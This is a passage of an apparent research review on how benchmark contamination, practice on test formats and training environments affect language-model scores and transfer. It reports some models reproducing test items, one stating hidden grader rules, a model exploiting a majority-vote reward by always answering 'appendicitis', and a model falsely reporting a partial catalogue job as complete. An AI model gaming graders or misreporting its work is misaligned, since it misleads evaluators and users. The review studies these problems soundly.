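Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, showed how much training on exact copies of test questions can raise a score. They trained small language models of older designs on the public test questions from nine of the ten benchmarks in a suite. One model, with only 69 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat the best score on the public leaderboard on all nine. On the tenth, a science quiz called OpenBookQA, it scored 0%, while the leaderboard's best model scored 97.2%. Guessing among the four options would have earned about 25%, so the small model probably had not learned to answer in the required form. This was a deliberate worst case, but it shows that high scores on nine public tests need not imply any ability on a tenth.

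Some released models have also memorised tests on a large scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four Chinese base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark. Its HumanEval output even included the typo "examble" from one of the problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

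The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, and it got about 86% of those right. It may have been trained on those questions too, since models don't always reproduce their training data. ERNIE's first place is therefore unreliable, but the evidence does not show that it is the weakest of the four.

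Grading rules can leak as well as questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. One task asked for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task did not mention them. While solving 63 tasks, the model stated apparent hidden rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A model could guess some of these rules, and another model did the judging, but guessing alone does not easily explain the difference between the two versions.

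Training on copies of a test can raise a model's score without making it better at similar problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Scores barely moved with ten copies or fewer and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains vanished. However, the largest model had 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without training on copies, so memorising was probably the only way it could improve. Larger models may learn more from the same copies.

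### Paraphrases, translations and online discussion

Developers usually search for contamination by looking for word sequences that the test and the training data share. OpenAI's check for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words. Such a filter would catch an exact copy of this invented question:

> A bakery sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many rolls does it sell in total that day?

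The question has 25 words, so every run of 13 includes the thirteenth word, the "in" before "the afternoon". Changing that one word to "during" is enough to defeat the filter. A fuller paraphrase leaves even less to find:

> Before noon a baker's shop sells 48 buns. After lunch it sells half that number. What is the day's total?

The longest run of words the two versions share is "sells 48", but the calculation and the answer, 72, are the same. A Chinese translation might share only the "48".

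In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much training on reworded or translated test questions can raise a model's score. They had a language model reword questions until a word-sequence filter no longer flagged them, then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the reworded versions. Its GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, raised its score on the English original from 54.8% to at least 80.9%. Filters that compare meaning can catch some of these copies, but a strict threshold misses paraphrases and a loose one flags unrelated questions on the same subject. Yang and colleagues therefore used a similarity search to find the closest matches and had a strong language model judge each one.

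Online discussion is even harder to filter because it may reveal an answer without repeating the question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that solution fragments and discussion records can remain after a developer removes the original questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which introduces a search tool that accepts near matches, lists 36 cases that exact search missed. One concerns the difference between direct and alternating current, which physics textbooks explain, so it is not always clear whether a text leaks an answer or teaches the subject.

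### How synthetic data can carry a test into training

Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text or tasks that a model has written. Typically, a strong model writes tasks, solutions or both. A checker discards the bad ones, for example by running code against tests, and another model trains on the rest.

Synthetic data can end up resembling a benchmark without anyone intending it. Developers may give the strong model a few examples from a benchmark's practice set to imitate. The strong model may have memorised test questions and produce variations on them when asked for a programming exercise. Developers may also keep whichever checker leads to the best benchmark scores, and so end up selecting tasks in the benchmark's style. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5.

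Some audits of synthetic data have found little or no overlap with test questions, but they checked only for shared word sequences, so they would have missed the bakery paraphrase. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, in its worst case, 5,991 of 10.5 million documents that a model had rewritten from web text, or 0.057%, shared a run of ten words with a test question. Even that small share could affect much of a test, since most benchmarks have fewer than 5,991 questions. *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic reasoning problems, found no shared runs of eight or 13 words with GPQA Diamond and concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain its gains.

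### Soft contamination

The most thorough search for subtler copies is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, and training on such examples soft contamination. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, including all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger body of text from the first stage. Software found the closest matches to each test question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

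Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The search also found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and Olmo's developers have since dealt with those copies.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on newly written duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark. The table gives the scores before and after this training, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate.

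| Benchmark | Other half, before | Other half, after | Related benchmark, before | Related benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions with no duplicates in its training data, so it had learned something about the benchmark as a whole. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow if it does not extend to related benchmarks, but the evidence that this one was shallow is weak. The benchmark related to MuSR was so hard that the model scored only slightly better than guessing both before and after training. The gain on MBPP did extend to a related benchmark, HumanEval, where it was larger than on MBPP itself.

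Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic share of duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, so they trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than copies trained on clean data. But MBPP questions involve everyday operations, such as flattening a nested list, that are common in ordinary code. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions, so scores on a typical reasoning benchmark may rise much less.

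### Looking for contamination from outside

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1:

- They searched the web for 513 questions and found 13.8% of them online together with their answers.
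- They had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. When the new wording referred to key subjects only indirectly, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.
- They hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked the models to restore it. On average, the models restored enough to flag 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

The first result shows only that models could have seen the questions. Indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone, and the study's tables are inconsistent about the size of the drop, which is 7.0 points averaged by model but 11.5 averaged by subject. A model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the 72.5% figure is probably far too high. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions and restored none of the hidden words, while the other models restored at least half. A fault in how Reddy and Karmakar collected the model's answers seems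 a more likely explanation than the distinctive kind of memorisation they propose.

A cleaner method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They called the new test GSM1k. Reviewers asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral model families did worse on them fairly consistently. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly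 memorised the test. However, a new test in the same format as the old one cannot detect gains from practising that format.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most popular coding benchmarks, partly because of contamination. It had built the benchmark in 2024 from public software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also gives faulty tasks as a reason. Engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed.

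The other reason was that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the task description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

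Contamination and overly strict tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass even a test that rejects every other working solution. But OpenAI published only examples of contamination and did not report the share of tasks each model remembered, so its evidence does not show how much contamination changed the models' ranking.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass, while others require details that a model would have to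 guess or remember. If the estimate is right, at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing their training data or checking it themselves. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found that only nine developers had disclosed enough for outsiders to judge the overlap with public tests. Four of these developers' models had open training data. For the other five, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, the developer had published an analysis or explained how it filtered the data.

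Anthropic was among the developers with no published analysis, but it described its filtering methods when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced those methods and found that they removed less than 1% of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. So readers may not know how much soft contamination remains even when a developer describes its filters in full. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* still called for developers to report on contamination routinely.

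### When practice is also learning

People learn mathematics and programming by working through problems like those in the exam, so a higher score from training on similar questions can reflect greater skill. A model that has practised flattening lists can flatten lists for its users. The MBPP result supports this view, since training on duplicates of one programming test improved scores on another. GSM1k gives some support too, since Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, solved over half of the new problems, although it did 6% worse on them than on GSM8K.

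Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers might reasonably aim to include all common tasks in the training data. For someone whose work consists of such tasks, a score that depends heavily on similar training examples can still be a fair guide to how well the model will do. But it is a much weaker guide to performance on tasks without similar examples in the training data. A model that has only learned to halve a number and add the result back would answer the bakery question correctly, as would one that can solve any arithmetic word problem. To help distinguish such models, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing each score alongside one from a related test, chosen so that the model does well above chance on it.

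## How much practice on the task format explains

A model can gain points from knowing how a test works, such as picking a letter from four options, even if it has never seen similar questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) estimated how much of the apparent progress in language models came from preparation for the tests. They define "training on the test task" as training that uses knowledge of what a test requires, but not the test questions themselves. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

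Practice on the task format takes several forms. Some developers, such as Qwen's, included examples of requests and good responses in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like questions and answers. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mix of training data by testing which mixes led to the best benchmark scores, which can prepare a model for a test even if no one writes practice questions.

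### Newer models at equal compute

The study covered 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Newer models often have more computing behind them, so a fair comparison has to hold compute constant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention the practices above. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

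A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training.
- c is the threshold, on the same logarithmic scale, below which models only guess.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C above the threshold.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.
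- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options.

Suppose the threshold on the multiple-choice test MMLU is 10²² operations, and each tenfold increase in compute above it adds 20 points. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should then score 25 + 20 = 45%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model trained with the same compute should score 52%.

The estimates of θ were 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training,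 and some went from guessing to well above chance. The newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice.

The adjustment changed the ranking as well as the trend, moving models by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and one model by 16. Newer models had greatly raised the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute, but the adjustment reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

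These figures describe progress at a fixed level of compute, so they don't imply that models stopped improving. Accuracy rose with compute both before and after the adjustment, and developers were using more compute. The equation also doesn't count making models smaller as progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with a similar amount of training compute, but it has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

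Practice also affects how suddenly abilities seem to appear as models grow, a pattern researchers call emergence. The older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, that threshold was more than 20 times lower. A small model may therefore fail a test more because the task is unfamiliar than because it lacks the ability being tested.

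### Recreating the gap

Equal scores after fine-tuning could have other causes, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap between newer and older models deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Further training of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

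Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of other tests. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both have four possible answers per question, but evaluators usually don't show the model the options. Instead, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its choice. The researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, which lists the options under letters, and rewrote MMLU in the format usually used for the other two. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

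| Test | Options hidden | Options listed | Options listed, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. This is the study's best evidence that format matters, because the questions and answers are the same in every column. If newer models had mainly memorised leaked answers, they should also have had an advantage when the options were hidden. Instead, they seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, without knowing more about the subjects. But hiding the options is not always the better way to test a model. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of testing base models and found that the best task formulation depends on the model's size.

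The GSM8K result is harder to attribute to format. Training on 600,000 solved mathematics problems could teach a model some mathematics as well as how to lay out an answer. The experiment shows that practice on similar problems can account for the newer models' lead, but it cannot separate familiarity with the test from skill at arithmetic word problems.

Practice on the task format also explains less of newer models' lead on harder tests. Newer models led on all five that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added. Equal training removed the lead on the science test GPQA and the reasoning test MuSR, but a significant lead remained on two others. The gap fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. This may be partly because the practice data did not match the tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most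 practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant 1.6. But newer models may also have been somewhat better at hard problems.

### Train-before-test

The adjustment can serve as a general way to compare models, which its developers call train-before-test:

1. Choose a benchmark that has a practice set separate from its test questions.
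2. Fine-tune a copy of every model on the same practice set.
3. Use a further set of questions to select the best version of each model.
4. Score the selected versions on the test questions and rank the models.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in a similar order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of models:

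τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 without extra training and 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time after the extra training, up from 76%. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

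Zhang and colleagues also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70% of the variance in the original scores and 86% after equal training. Unequal practice may therefore have made models' abilities look more specialised than they were, which bears on the debate about a general factor.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement, for instance if some models respond better to fine-tuning whatever the task. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text published in 2025, after the models' release. Base models' ranking on this measure before fine-tuning closely matched their benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that train-before-test reveals a difference that already existed between the models. The match was weaker, at 0.51, for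 models that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

Much of the agreement comes from differences in size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models beat very small ones on almost any test. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of model pairs in opposite order. People often choose between models of similar size, and the method helps them much less than they would expect from the headline figures.

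Zhang and colleagues achieved part of the improvement without training. When they put five solved examples in the prompt instead, the average tau was 0.61. Their choice of benchmarks may also favour train-before-test, because they dropped five tests on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. Most of the remaining tests are multiple-choice, so the results are weaker evidence about tests that require long answers or many steps of work.

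### Preparing a model with one labelled example

Train-before-test needs suitable practice data, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of a substitute can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used. Training every model on the same data may therefore still favor some models over others.

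Wang and Heckel's alternative uses RL and needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model attempts that question repeatedly and earns a reward for each correct answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test requires. In the second stage, it practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. If 14 responses give the answer 72 and no other answer is as common, those 14 earn the reward. This makes the model more consistent but gives it no outside information about which answers are right.

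Wang and Heckel gave the same RL preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had already learned a lot of mathematics, and to several versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, the reasoning versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the preparation, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the reasoning versions. In a test with a smaller Llama model, the base version's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and the reasoning version's lead shrank from 49 points to 6.

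The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept a consistent lead. Its developers had used distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. Distillation can supply methods that the base model would not have found by practising alone, so it makes sense that the lead lasted.

The improvement does not seem to come from memorising particular questions. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, accuracy was almost the same on both. But the method can fail badly if the model hasn't already learned what the task requires. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because a unanimous answer always earns the reward. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, because correct solutions can differ in their text.

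The narrowing of the gap from 27 points to almost nothing probably overstates the effect of equal preparation. The original scores came from other researchers' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves and limited each response to 3,072 tokens (short pieces of text). The Llama reasoning model scored 46.3% after the extra training, down from 50.0% in its original paper. Different test conditions may explain that fall and some of the narrowing.

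Length limits can strongly affect such comparisons. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 RL-trained models with their starting models, all of which reason at length before answering. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often a model finished within the limit. When Yang raised the limit to about 64,000 tokens, the starting models recovered most of the points they had lost by not finishing. A tight limit can therefore hide the ability of models that write long solutions, which may include DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

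### Whether equal potential means equal capability

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. But they remove differences in familiarity by training models with RL on mathematics problems. If a short course of this training brings a base model to the same level as models trained for longer, the base model may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it quickly.

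Several results support the view that models mostly had the ability before RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after RL. Before RL, the model had solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Yang measured RL-trained models' gains on problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and subtracted the gains in the opposite direction. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. These models were fairly small, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about the general question. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can teach a model to combine simple steps into solutions that it could not produce before.

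Even if RL mostly strengthens existing abilities, the improvement goes well beyond answer format. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its MATH-500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. Formatting therefore accounted for only 1.2 of the 8.2 points. Yang likewise found that when the starting model already had enough space to finish, the RL-trained version scored higher on physics problems in all 16 cases, by about 3 points on average.

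This reliability is valuable to users. A model may solve a problem in one attempt out of four, but the user usually can't tell which of the four answers is right. Two models that would perform equally well after further training can differ greatly in usefulness as released. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang therefore recommends ordinary leaderboards to people who want to use a model immediately, and train-before-test rankings to those who plan to adapt one. A score obtained after preparation also doesn't directly measure how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, which is part of general capability.

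Train-before-test also assumes that practice stops helping after a certain point and that the extra training brings every model to that point. In the earlier example, model B trailed model A by 5 points in capability but had 10 points more preparation. If the extra training adds the same number of points to each, B still wins by 5. A comes out ahead only if both models reach the point where practice stops helping. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state this assumption, and it has some support because older models caught up with newer ones. It may be less safe when a lab has trained a model on thousands of varied tasks, because brief fine-tuning might not bring a rival model to the same point.

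The evidence comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters in Zhang and colleagues' study and 7 billion in Wang and Heckel's reasoning comparison. Outsiders cannot freely retrain the leading closed models, so applying train-before-test to them would require their developers' cooperation. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers for this restriction and suggest that wider use of the method would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning.

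The cost of practice data would be another obstacle for tests of computer work. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, 1,000 practice tasks for one benchmark would cost $200,000 to $2 million, not including computing costs. Labs already pay such sums to train their own models, but few independent evaluators could afford them for every benchmark they use.

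## Whether skills learned in training environments carry over

A lab that trains a model on simulated office work wants it to get better at real office work, and preferably at other things too. Researchers call it transfer when training on one set of tasks improves performance on tasks outside that set. If a benchmark score is the sum of general capability and preparation for that one test, transfer is the part of a score gain that counts as general capability.

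### Why a held-out set is not enough

The usual way to check whether skills carry over is to set some tasks aside before training and test the model on them afterwards. This guards against memorised answers, but the held-out tasks have the same tools, templates and grader as the training tasks. Suppose an environment for expense reports always keeps the receipts in one folder, and its grader checks only the total in one spreadsheet cell. A model can learn to open that folder and fill in that cell without checking whether the receipts are valid. It will do just as well on the held-out expense reports, but it may be no better at handling expense reports at any real company than it was before training.

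A model's score on held-out tasks can overstate its general ability, even when those tasks are harder than the ones it trained on. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on only the easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the hard tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. But when they trained the model on all of WebShop's tasks and tested it in four other environments, its scores there rose by an average of only 4.75 points, so most of what it had learned was apparently specific to WebShop.

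### What a good transfer test needs

The test tasks and their grader should come from outside the training environment. In a Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) add that the external scores should not influence the reward, the training settings, which version of the model is kept, or when training stops. A team that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best external score has made the external test part of its training.

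The model also needs to run under the same conditions before and after training, with the same tools and length limits. Its starting score should leave room to rise or fall, and the test should have enough tasks to detect a change of a few points. Using several tests that vary in how closely they resemble the training tasks helps, because a gain on a very similar test is weak evidence of gains on the others.

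Ideally, researchers would also repeat the training, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different models, and train a comparison copy for just as long on other tasks. Without that copy, it is hard to know whether the particular environment helped or any practice at finishing long tasks would have done the same. Few published experiments meet all these conditions.

### Office practice and coding tests

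The Surge study meets several of them. Mehta and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office-type tasks in 27 categories, none of which involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model rarely solved these tasks at first, so the researchers began by training it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained it with RL on the same tasks.

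On 40 held-out office tasks, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Scores also rose on all five external tests. The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most informative, because the benchmark is large and the training tasks did not cover software. The gain amounts to about 42 more of the benchmark's 731 tasks solved, or roughly 2.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was 2.8 points. The largest external gain, 9.6 points, was on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks across many applications. However, this test was not very independent of the training, because Surge had modelled the training tasks on it, reused some of its tools, and considered its scores when choosing which models to start from and imitate.

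The model's behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that a habit of checking its work carried over. It ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts after training, up from 37.5%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. The researchers also saw it check office work against its source, a habit that is useful in almost any job. In one held-out task, the original model produced a partial list of 44 books for a library catalogue, read its own file back and reported that the job was complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that they contained the same 347 authors.

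Other explanations remain possible. The reward gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the gain may come from giving up less often. Mehta and colleagues did not test the two training stages separately, so some of the new habits may have come from imitating Kimi K2.6. They also report only one training run. Surge sells training data, so it benefits commercially when such data appear to produce general skill.

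An earlier Surge study found a similar pattern with a different model and no imitation stage. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer support department for a seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. They trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a single pass through 1,000 tasks. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On Toolathlon, the number of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 10 to 19 out of 108. The researchers credit the environment's realism and variety, but they did not train a copy of the model on a simpler version, so the experiment does not show which features mattered.

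### Why points on different tests are hard to compare

It is tempting to divide the external gain by the in-house gain and call the result the share that carried over. On that reckoning, a third of the office model's improvement reached SWE-Bench Pro. But a point is harder to gain on some tests than on others, and it depends on the starting score. The S-shaped curve that relates ability to scores offers a rough correction:

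change in ability = ln(after / (1 − after)) − ln(before / (1 − before))

The table applies this formula to the results of both Surge studies. τ²-Bench tests how well a model handles customer service conversations, and BFCL tests whether it calls software functions correctly.

| Training | Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | 1.23 |
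| Office tasks | Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 0.49 |
| Office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 0.32 |
| Office tasks | τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 0.22 |
| Office tasks | BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| Office tasks | Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| Customer support | Held-out support tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 | 0.54 |
| Customer support | τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 0.37 |
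| Customer support | Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 0.40 |
| Customer support | BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.74 |

For the model trained on customer support, the gain on BFCL Parallel is the smallest in points but the largest in ability, because the model made half as many errors as before. For the model trained on office work, the in-house gain is the largest on both measures. But it is a rise from 4 to 11 solved tasks out of 40, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points. The conversion from points to ability is also crude, because it assumes that all the tasks in a test are equally difficult. The Surge results are decent evidence that some skill carried over, but we can't tell from them what fraction did.

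### Skills that stayed where the model learned them

Xi and colleagues found much less transfer when they trained small models in one environment at a time. Besides WebShop, they used a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world where an agent follows instructions (BabyAI). The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in points.

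| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both require good searches. The original model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list, which WebShop does not provide. Tests inside BabyAI could not have revealed the decline on WebShop.

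In a study of a much larger model, gains also shrank as the tests became less similar to the training tasks. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 124-billion-parameter model to build small web applications. Its score rose by 14.4 points on the main benchmark for this work, and by 4.5 points on a second benchmark of similar work with different tasks and grading rules. On five less closely related tests, which included code editing, following instructions and competition mathematics, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.2 points.

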